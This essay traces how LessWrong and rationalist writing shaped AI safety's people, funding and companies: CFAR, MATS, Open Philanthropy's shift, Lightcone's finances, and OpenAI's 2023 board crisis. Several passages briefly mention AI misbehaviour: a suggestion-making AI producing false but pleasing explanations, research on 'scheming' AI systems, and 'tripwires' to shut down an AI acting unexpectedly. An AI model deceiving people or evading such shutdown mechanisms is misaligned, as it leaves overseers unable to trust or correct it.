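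CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared the answers 135 people gave shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. Another 61 people completed only the first survey. Satisfaction with work or study rose by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 64th percentile of the original group. People also felt less stuck and reported finding useful new techniques more often, about every 59 days instead of every 98. Their incomes and working hours didn't change significantly.

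The study had no control group. The average participant was 27, and many people that age become more settled at work over a year. Some may have signed up during a difficult period that would have ended anyway.

Keys found no significant improvement in reasoning, the skill CFAR is named after, but the tests were too weak to show whether there was one. On three of the four tests, participants showed no measurable bias even before the workshop. The fourth was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. Before the workshop, 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different set of participants did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

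Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, later concluded that it had failed to develop a really effective art of rationality. She thought going through the motions of teaching the subject was easier, and more immediately rewarding, than testing whether the techniques worked. If she is right, participants may have changed careers more because of the people they met than because of the lessons.

### Novels for olympiad winners

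Some of Yudkowsky's admirers have tried to start the process earlier by giving HPMOR to gifted teenagers. The largest effort was in Russia. According to *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, a crowdfunding campaign paid for 21,000 copies, of which 11,000 went to backers. In December 2022, the organiser began sending some of the rest to winners of science and mathematics olympiads. Of the first 400 recipients, about 250 also asked for *Human Compatible*, a book about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

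The total later reached about 1,500 students, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and computing. The organiser had their contact details but no time to write to them. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, the organiser reports only one follow-up, an email that told some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows. Another 2,126 copies went to libraries, and 6,000 were left over.

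This doesn't show that the books had no effect, because nobody asked the students whether they had read them. But it was a large project with almost no plan for the next step. The organiser argued that a Russian-speaking researcher would do more good by calling the most promising medallists than by doing most kinds of alignment research. One commenter said the whole idea "screams 'cult tactic'". The organiser replied that capable people should be able to learn about the problem and decide for themselves whether to work on it. The students had asked for the books, which supports the reply, but a teenager who requests a fantasy novel may not realise that someone hopes to recruit them.

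In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on existential risk and similar problems, recommended a grant of $28,000 to give copies of HPMOR to winners of two international mathematics competitions. Critics on the EA Forum asked why anyone hoping to interest students in effective altruism would choose a book that hardly mentions it, and what evidence showed that the money was well spent.

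SPARC, the summer programme that looked cheapest in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, has better evidence behind it. Its students spend time with the staff and each other, and can stay in touch with them, unlike someone who gets a book in the post. But SPARC also picks students who were likely to do well, so its advantage over other programmes is probably smaller than it looks.

### Courses and fellowships

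Someone who wants to work on AI safety today is more likely to apply to a training programme than to wait for suggestions from friends on LessWrong. BlueDot runs introductory courses, ARENA teaches the engineering skills needed for safety research, and MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors.

Most of the published results come from alumni who chose to answer a survey. In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 83% to 100% of respondents from each recent cohort have ties to an AI safety organisation. Each cohort has only 4 to 20 respondents, and people with good news are more likely to reply. The same table links all 18 respondents from the latest cohort to a leading AI company and 94% to a safety organisation, so the categories must overlap. They may also include looser ties than a current job.

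An earlier survey shows how much non-response matters. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) is based on answers from 46% of the people who had attended the first four programmes. Even if all the respondents had been working on AI safety, the share of all attendees doing so could have been anywhere from 46% to 100%.

The alumni's explanations of how MATS helped are more informative. They mentioned research skill most often, 32 times, but 30 people said MATS had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional contacts and 21 a reference from a mentor. MATS evidently helps people get hired as well as teaching them. Getting hired matters a lot to the person who gets the job, but less to the field if an equally good applicant would otherwise have had it.

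*Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page, reports that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 cohort were working full-time in AI safety. This is impressive for an introductory course, but many people presumably took it because they were already planning to change career. The same page puts the cost of a career change at between $5,000 and $40,000, depending on the programme. Some programmes, such as MATS, give each person more individual attention than others, such as ARENA. A programme's true cost per career change is higher if some of its students would have switched without it.

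Many people who want to work in AI safety don't manage it. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the program's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. A few years ago, some people who had finished BlueDot's course complained that they had no idea what to do next. They had come away believing that taking enough courses would eventually make them researchers, and a few gave up on AI safety when they discovered how much harder becoming one was. Alumni surveys are likely to miss people who give up.

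Some people who do get into the field later change employers without leaving it. Jacob Hilton studied reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and reward, at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. He told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" there, and that people could still do research with no obvious commercial use even as the commercial side grew. He thought it would probably be different now. Hilton now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

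### How many people work on AI safety?

In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 had been 400, including 300 in technical work. The technical workforce grew by an average of about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. At that rate, it would have reached roughly 750 by September 2026.

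McAleese listed organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. Readers soon reported that some counts were too low and others too high. Someone at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical researchers, where McAleese had counted 10, and thought the list left out many Chinese groups. Someone at a Cambridge institute, which McAleese had listed with 25 people, guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also omits researchers who work on safety at organisations that don't advertise it, so the true total is probably higher.

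Only part of this workforce can have entered the field through the forums. The list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces EU law, and 15 at the AI Now Institute, whose researchers mostly study harms that AI is causing today. The technical side has closer ties to LessWrong, but it also includes university groups whose leaders came from mainstream computer science.

### Does it help or hurt to have a separate community?

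Ahmed and co-authors worry that the community's recruiting and its research reinforce each other. On the same forums, people are drawn into the community, learn what a good argument looks like, publish their work and find the readers who judge it. This makes moral conviction hard to separate from factual claims. A reviewer who joined the field out of fear of AI may go easy on a paper that confirms the fear.

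A theorem by the social scientist Scott Page shows that a group can lose accuracy when its members think alike. When people estimate a number and the group takes the average, the group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose some AI capability will arrive in 10 years. One pair of forecasters guesses 6 and 8 years, and another pair guesses 6 and 12. Both pairs have individual errors of 4 and 2 years. But the first pair's average is 7, which is 3 years off, and the second pair's is 9, only 1 year off, because its members were wrong in opposite directions. Disagreement helps only if the people who disagree are about as well informed as everyone else.

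Transformer gives examples of how this may harm research. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI systems with the ape language research of the 1970s, in which people who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. The group wanted better evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the work in question, so Transformer had little to gain from making the field look bad.

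Some evidence also suggests that outsiders rarely check the field's results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not compare them with ordinary machine learning papers. Those might cite such checks no more often, so insularity may not be the cause. Nine of the ten alignment papers did discuss their limitations or remaining risks.

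The best argument for a separate community is that for years hardly anyone else wanted to do this work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". A student who wanted to study it in 2015 would have struggled to find a supervisor. Lightcone argues that much of the research on its sites would never have appeared without them. Christiano had his own blog but published one of his most influential essays, "What Failure Looks Like", only on the Alignment Forum. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2021 that LessWrong had encouraged him to polish and publish dialogues he had been keeping private. Both examples come from Lightcone, but it is hard to think of a journal that would have published these pieces.

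Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, compared with three years in most other fields. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. A careful comment on LessWrong the next day may well be more useful than a formal review.

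The argument from neglect has weakened since then. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, so people who once had no academic audience could now find one. The argument from speed still applies, but researchers can post a paper online at once and send it to a conference later, as most machine learning researchers already do. When Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they mostly gave other reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

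## How did the ideas come to direct large donors' money?

A few large funders have supplied much of the money for AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, left the fullest record of how one of them, Open Philanthropy, came to care about AI. In 2012 he argued on LessWrong against giving money to Yudkowsky's institute. Four years later he was directing Open Philanthropy's money towards reducing the danger the institute had been warning about.

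### Karnofsky's case against the institute

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people in Yudkowsky's circle. Some of them, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, also pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that he enjoyed Overcoming Bias and liked how bluntly these people argued, but distrusted a five-page essay with such an enormous conclusion. When he tried similar arguments on friends, they generally found them crazy but hard to refute.

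He was most put off by the lack of endorsements from recognised experts. He assumed that experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks, and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he didn't think donating to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a good use of donors' money.

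People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained why he wouldn't recommend it. His post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), made three main objections to the institute's plans. He published it only on LessWrong because he expected everyone interested to see it there.

Karnofsky's first objection was to the institute's goal of a "Friendly" AI, a superhuman machine with goals that suit humanity. He imagined that the institute had built one, had an apparently airtight argument that it was safe, and had asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check that argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai pointing out that cryptographers still make mistakes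 in their security proofs after decades of practice.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and reports it, whereas an "agent" also takes the action. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route but leaves the driving to you. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that superhuman AI could too. He thought that agents were more dangerous and that the institute was encouraging people to build them.

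Finally, he thought the institute's predictions were too specific, because they relied on a sudden jump to a machine better than people at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would change the world first and make any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

He also doubted that the institute was competent. Its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational but had achieved little, and they spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Supporters often told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Like Yudkowsky, he rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging. He suggested that donors who cared about extinction should set their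 money aside until they found a better organisation.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, answered the third objection by arguing that a research team needn't commit to one theory, and that part of its job would be to learn which kinds of research were likely to stay relevant as AI developed. In the comments he added that the institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that an outside accountant could audit its books.

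Yudkowsky challenged the distinction between tools and agents. He argued that even a program that only makes suggestions has to explain them well enough for people to judge them, which is harder than it sounds. If you ask a chess computer why you should move a pawn, the true answer is a search through billions of possible moves. A program designed to produce suggestions people like may also produce false explanations for them. He also thought that deciding whether tools were safer than agents was a job for the kind of specialist the institute wanted to train.

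Karnofsky thanked them both but still thought that an organisation with a very broad mission needs a very impressive team. One reader asked what such a team would look like, and how likely one was to appear in the next five or ten years if donors held their money back. This was a good question, because waiting for a better organisation makes sense only if one is likely to appear in time.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

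In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know more people who worked on AI. They told him that most of their colleagues weren't interested in the subjects MIRI worked on, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. Few seemed to have specific reasons for dismissing the risk.

The biggest change came with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't find the critics convincing, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools.

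A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that he had been wrong to assume the experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't voiced. He decided that no academic field covered the question, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

Progress in AI mattered too, though he ranked it lower. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. Both weakened his case for tools. He also came to expect powerful AI much sooner.

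Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, when it helped pay for a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had also received money from Elon Musk. In 2016 Karnofsky made AI a priority. He put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at more than 10% by 2036. He wrote that without this belief he would probably still have funded work on AI risk, but given it a lower priority.

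### How much of this was due to LessWrong?

Karnofsky says he had known the forum's main arguments since 2007 and thought he understood them, but accepted their conclusion only after seeing how experts reacted to a book that repeated them. This may suggest that a respected author and a public endorsement can persuade a large donor when years of blog posts have not.

But the community had first drawn his attention to AI risk. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a summary on Open Philanthropy's blog, wrote that he used to see AI risk as "a strange preoccupation" of effective altruists and now thought they had been early to notice something important. Without them, he might have paid no attention to the reception of Bostrom's book. Bostrom was also listed as an early contributor to Overcoming Bias, so the book's influence was not wholly separate from the community's.

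Conversations with people in the community also influenced Karnofsky. In January 2014 he had a long discussion with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, transcribed in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*. He cited a discussion with them as one reason he stopped thinking that MIRI's case depended on tiny probabilities. He learned that MIRI's staff expected to show that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%. Shulman's careful reading of the evidence also impressed him.

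He also got some of his technical advice through this network. In 2016 he wrote that the advisers he had consulted most about AI were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He warned that they were early in their careers and didn't represent AI researchers as a whole. If they were also among the friends who told him what other researchers thought, part of his evidence about outside opinion came from people close to the movement.

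By 2016 Karnofsky took arguments more seriously if they were simple, had surprising conclusions and contained no obvious flaw, partly because the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used simple reasoning to defend equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery when few others did. Alexander had drawn almost the opposite lesson from reading Velikovsky. But Karnofsky still wanted to investigate an argument thoroughly before spending money on it, which most readers of a blog post can't do. He thought people with little time could reasonably keep giving to GiveWell's charities.

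Karnofsky's change of view also led Open Philanthropy to begin making grants to help effective altruism grow. It put the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who was also Karnofsky's housemate, in charge of them. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind.

### Yudkowsky's complaint about the money

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and the Oxford effective altruists had badly underestimated both how soon powerful AI might arrive and how likely it was to kill everyone. He thought these beliefs had determined what got funded and had crowded out better beliefs.

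He gave two examples. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, based partly on the computing power of brains and on evolution. A report by Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. As passengers begin to listen to someone shouting about lifeboats, the man announces that he has calculated a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink within a week. Yudkowsky asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled large sums before ChatGPT came out.

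The Oxford part of the charge drew a direct rebuttal. In 2017, Toby Ord had asked eight researchers at Bostrom's institute when they expected AI to match human abilities. Their individual median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the group's median was 2034. William MacAskill wrote that his own forecasts at the time had been wrong, but that he did not speak for everyone in Oxford.

People who had worked with Open Philanthropy gave more mixed answers in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One former researcher at an institute it funded agreed that a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarized Open Philanthropy's views in 2020. But the researcher didn't think these views had much effect on technical grants, because almost everyone prefers to prepare for the cases where AI comes soon. Open Philanthropy's staff had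 also tried not to influence grantees. One staff member had refused to tell the researcher what they believed about a question, so that grantees wouldn't simply adopt their views.

The person who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, made a similar point. He had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AI was ten, five or even three years away. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of it arriving by 2036 was reason enough to act urgently. He now put the chance above 50% by about 2031, and accepted that his old forecasts might count as bad. But he doubted that the people who expected AI soonest would have spent the money better, since many of them wanted less work on policy.

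Open Philanthropy had at least been ahead of most outsiders. One commenter noted that Cotra's report had predicted that training one AI system would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, forecasters chosen for their good records expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Yudkowsky suspected that such forecasters had picked up on what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. This seems unlikely, because forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given a number closer to Cotra's.

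The replies make a good case that Open Philanthropy didn't wait for its median forecast to come true before acting. They are less reassuring about how it treated MIRI. One commenter had heard that academics told Open Philanthropy's staff that MIRI's people were cranks, and that the staff feared for their own credibility. The same commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount because of the signal a larger grant would send. This account is second-hand, and most of the people defending Open Philanthropy had worked for it or taken its money. Comparing the grants it made with those it turned down would provide better evidence than these recollections.

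Yudkowsky replied that sincere people could still fool themselves. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff had believed what suited their funders and friends without noticing how hard that was to avoid. The case he had made for years eventually moved a great deal of money, but he came to think that the views of the people spending it did more harm than good after ChatGPT came out.

By then Muehlhauser, who had defended the institute against Karnofsky in 2012, was working at Open Philanthropy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he objected to the idea that Open Philanthropy had a single view of the danger, and said his own had been bleak since 2010.

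### Tallinn, Thiel and Buterin

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, was convinced much earlier than Karnofsky. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), the transcript of a debate between them, Tallinn defended the Singularity Institute and quoted a Google researcher who had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. He also suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky raised many of the objections he would repeat in 2012, so the two men reached different conclusions after hearing much the same case.

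Tallinn has since become one of the main donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund asks recommenders to judge applications using software that SFF built with Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, SFF and two other grant programmes had used the system to distribute more than $100 million in the five years to late 2024. LessWrong's team has therefore helped to shape how donors choose projects, as well as what they read. Lightcone is also one of SFF's grantees, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit this, SFF bars recommenders from judging their friends' applications, and about half have usually had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone.

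Peter Thiel, the technology investor, is a weaker example of the writing's influence. In 2012 supporters of the Singularity Institute named Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as its most impressive backers. Karnofsky had not seen either man publicly agree with the institute's specific views, and after watching them speak at its conferences, he thought both disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky guessed that they might simply like the conferences or want to encourage ambitious technology.

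Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, which helped keep LessWrong running. Lightcone thanked them without describing their reasons. They may have given because they enjoyed the forum or valued its debates, whether or not its essays had changed their minds. Alexander's $100,000 gift that year is easier to explain, since he had written for the site for years.

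### How Lightcone lost most of its funders

Lightcone needed these gifts because its income had collapsed. It had to cut its spending from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. One of its three largest funders, the Future Fund, disappeared when FTX went bankrupt. Lightcone had to return about half of what it had received from the fund, and spent another 15% on legal fees.

The second loss, which was harder to foresee, came when Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, decided to stop funding rationalist community building. According to Lightcone, this ruled out almost any project that did such work, even if it was a small part of the project and there was a good case for the rest. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought that Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that might harm the reputation of Good Ventures' co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Habryka had just lost a major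 funder, so his account is not neutral.

Karnofsky had helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and had left the following April, according to *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (Berger, 2024). Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety research and training, and Habryka believed that most of its AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. So Good Ventures' money still helped people work on a problem that many of them had first read about on LessWrong, but it could no longer pay for the site.

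That left SFF, whose support had halved. Tallinn and an associated fund had provided $1.7 million towards Lightcone's settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, partly as an advance on future donations. Until Lightcone had worked off $1.29 million of this, Tallinn planned to pay only half of whatever SFF's recommenders awarded it. Habryka estimated that Lightcone could count on about a sixth of its 2022 funding.

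Advertising could not have filled the gap. Habryka estimated that ads on LessWrong would bring in about $40,000 a year, while the site cost more than $1 million. Lighthaven did better because event organisers pay to use it. In late 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure published its figures for that year:

| | Net cost to donors, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven, after $3.2 million in revenue | $0.4 million |
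| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, postponed from 2024 | $1 million |
| Total | $3.1 million |

Donations almost exactly covered the total. Without the postponed interest, Lightcone expected to need about $2 million for 2026. Habryka wrote that he would probably close the organisation and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million, though he would find somewhere to keep LessWrong's essays online. SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million of donations, or $325,000 at most. The rate would have been 25% without the FTX debt.

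By then, Open Philanthropy had renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a name it said better fit its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In principle, some of those donors could fund what Good Ventures will not. But Habryka reported that Coefficient Giving still seemed to be blacklisting Lightcone.

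## How far did the ideas shape the AI companies?

The arguments about AI also reached people who went on to build it. In its late-2024 appeal to donors, Lightcone Infrastructure claimed that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). A year later, Lightcone repeated the claim and largely stood by it. All the evidence it gave is in one footnote, and it was asking for millions of dollars both times, so the claim needs independent support.

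### DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few researchers would admit to wanting to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legg wanted to build it and also thought it was dangerous. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and posted on LessWrong in its early days. According to a Lightcone footnote, Legg directly credits Yudkowsky for his decision to work on AGI. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

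Yudkowsky's circle also helped DeepMind find money. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran with Peter Thiel's support. According to *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz, they hoped to meet Thiel there, and Yudkowsky introduced them to him at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked about chess instead of the company, and Thiel invited the pair back to pitch it. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn also invested, and Google bought the company in 2014.

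The introduction shows that Yudkowsky had useful contacts, but not that Thiel shared his fears. After watching Thiel speak, Karnofsky doubted that he did. Tallinn did share Yudkowsky's fears, so his investment is easier to connect with the argument about extinction.

LessWrong itself is less likely to have played a part, because Yudkowsky opened the site in February 2009, after Legg had finished the thesis and only about a year before DeepMind began. If Yudkowsky drew Legg into the field, he did it through earlier writing or in person. Lightcone's evidence about Hassabis is weaker, consisting of his references to LessWrong ideas and his talks at the summit and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. A founder looking for investors had good reason to speak at the summit whatever he believed.

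### OpenAI's founders and their first worries

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. Altman and Musk had already written publicly about the dangers of AI. In August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a two-part essay in early 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended the same book. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Karnofsky, and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI.

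These acknowledgements are better evidence than most of what Lightcone offers. They show that months before OpenAI existed, its future chief executive was taking comments on this subject from the head of Yudkowsky's institute, but not how much those comments changed his mind.

In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Altman accepted that the technology was dangerous, but he took the danger as a reason to build it himself, which was far from what Yudkowsky advised.

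The email became public through a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, in which he accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Musk said OpenAI was founded expressly because of the risk of runaway AGI, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). By the trial, both men had a great deal to gain from their own accounts of 2015, so what they wrote before founding the company is more trustworthy. Those writings show that both were worried about AI, though Musk may also have wanted control, perhaps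 because of that worry.

Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI from inside. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was small compared with the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders said donors had pledged, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy and living in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

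### Why did OpenAI's board remove Altman?

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Many people guessed that effective altruists on the board had acted out of fear of AI. Testimony from Musk's lawsuit has since explained much of what happened, and most of it concerns honesty.

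Sutskever testified in October 2025 that, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He thought they should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

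One of the memo's complaints did involve safety. It accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about whether a new model needed review by OpenAI's internal safety board. Murati repeated the charge under oath, testifying that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Her testimony is weaker confirmation than it seems, because she had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. Sutskever never checked the story with the lawyer concerned, and told the court he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

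The other directors had their own complaints. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, which she saw as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying" in her testimony (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026). Directors of a company outside AI might fire a chief executive for the same reasons. D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and is not known as an effective altruist, probably asked Sutskever for his memo.

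An exchange after Altman's firing suggests that ideas about AI risk also mattered. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer makes sense for someone who thinks a badly run AI company is worse than none. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he thought she was definitely wrong that week.

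The board also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports Sutskever's testimony that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while other directors, especially Toner, were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to connect Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. A month before the firing, Toner had published an article that Sutskever recalled as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. The connections are real, but OpenAI had an interest in making the vote look like a plot. The connections gave Toner a reason to trust Anthropic's founders in a crisis, but they don't explain why D'Angelo voted the same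 way, or why Sutskever wanted Altman gone but opposed the merger.

Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Toner and McCauley left the board. Sutskever thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced. OpenAI's founders had given a nonprofit board the power to stop the company for humanity's sake, but its directors couldn't even replace the chief executive once the staff and investors opposed it.

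### Anthropic and effective altruism

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 because they disagreed about how to run an AI company given the technology's rapid progress and risks, according to Drew, a reporter at The Information. Some of the tension was older. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, describes how Amodei's safety team worried, before GPT-3's training had begun, that the model might reach AGI. That worry delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI by months. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI.

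Amodei also pushed OpenAI to review research for "information hazards", a term Bostrom popularized for true information that could do harm if it spread. He made much of his team's code and many of its chat channels private while OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their work. His use of the term suggests where some of his ideas came from, though secrecy is common in technology companies.

Anthropic got most of its early money from three men who had publicly supported effective altruism or work on AI risk. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz joined it. The second round, in 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about $500 million of that, which was roughly 70% of the total from both rounds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had not yet invested, and Anthropic had no product on sale, so these early investors were betting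 on its people and its purpose.

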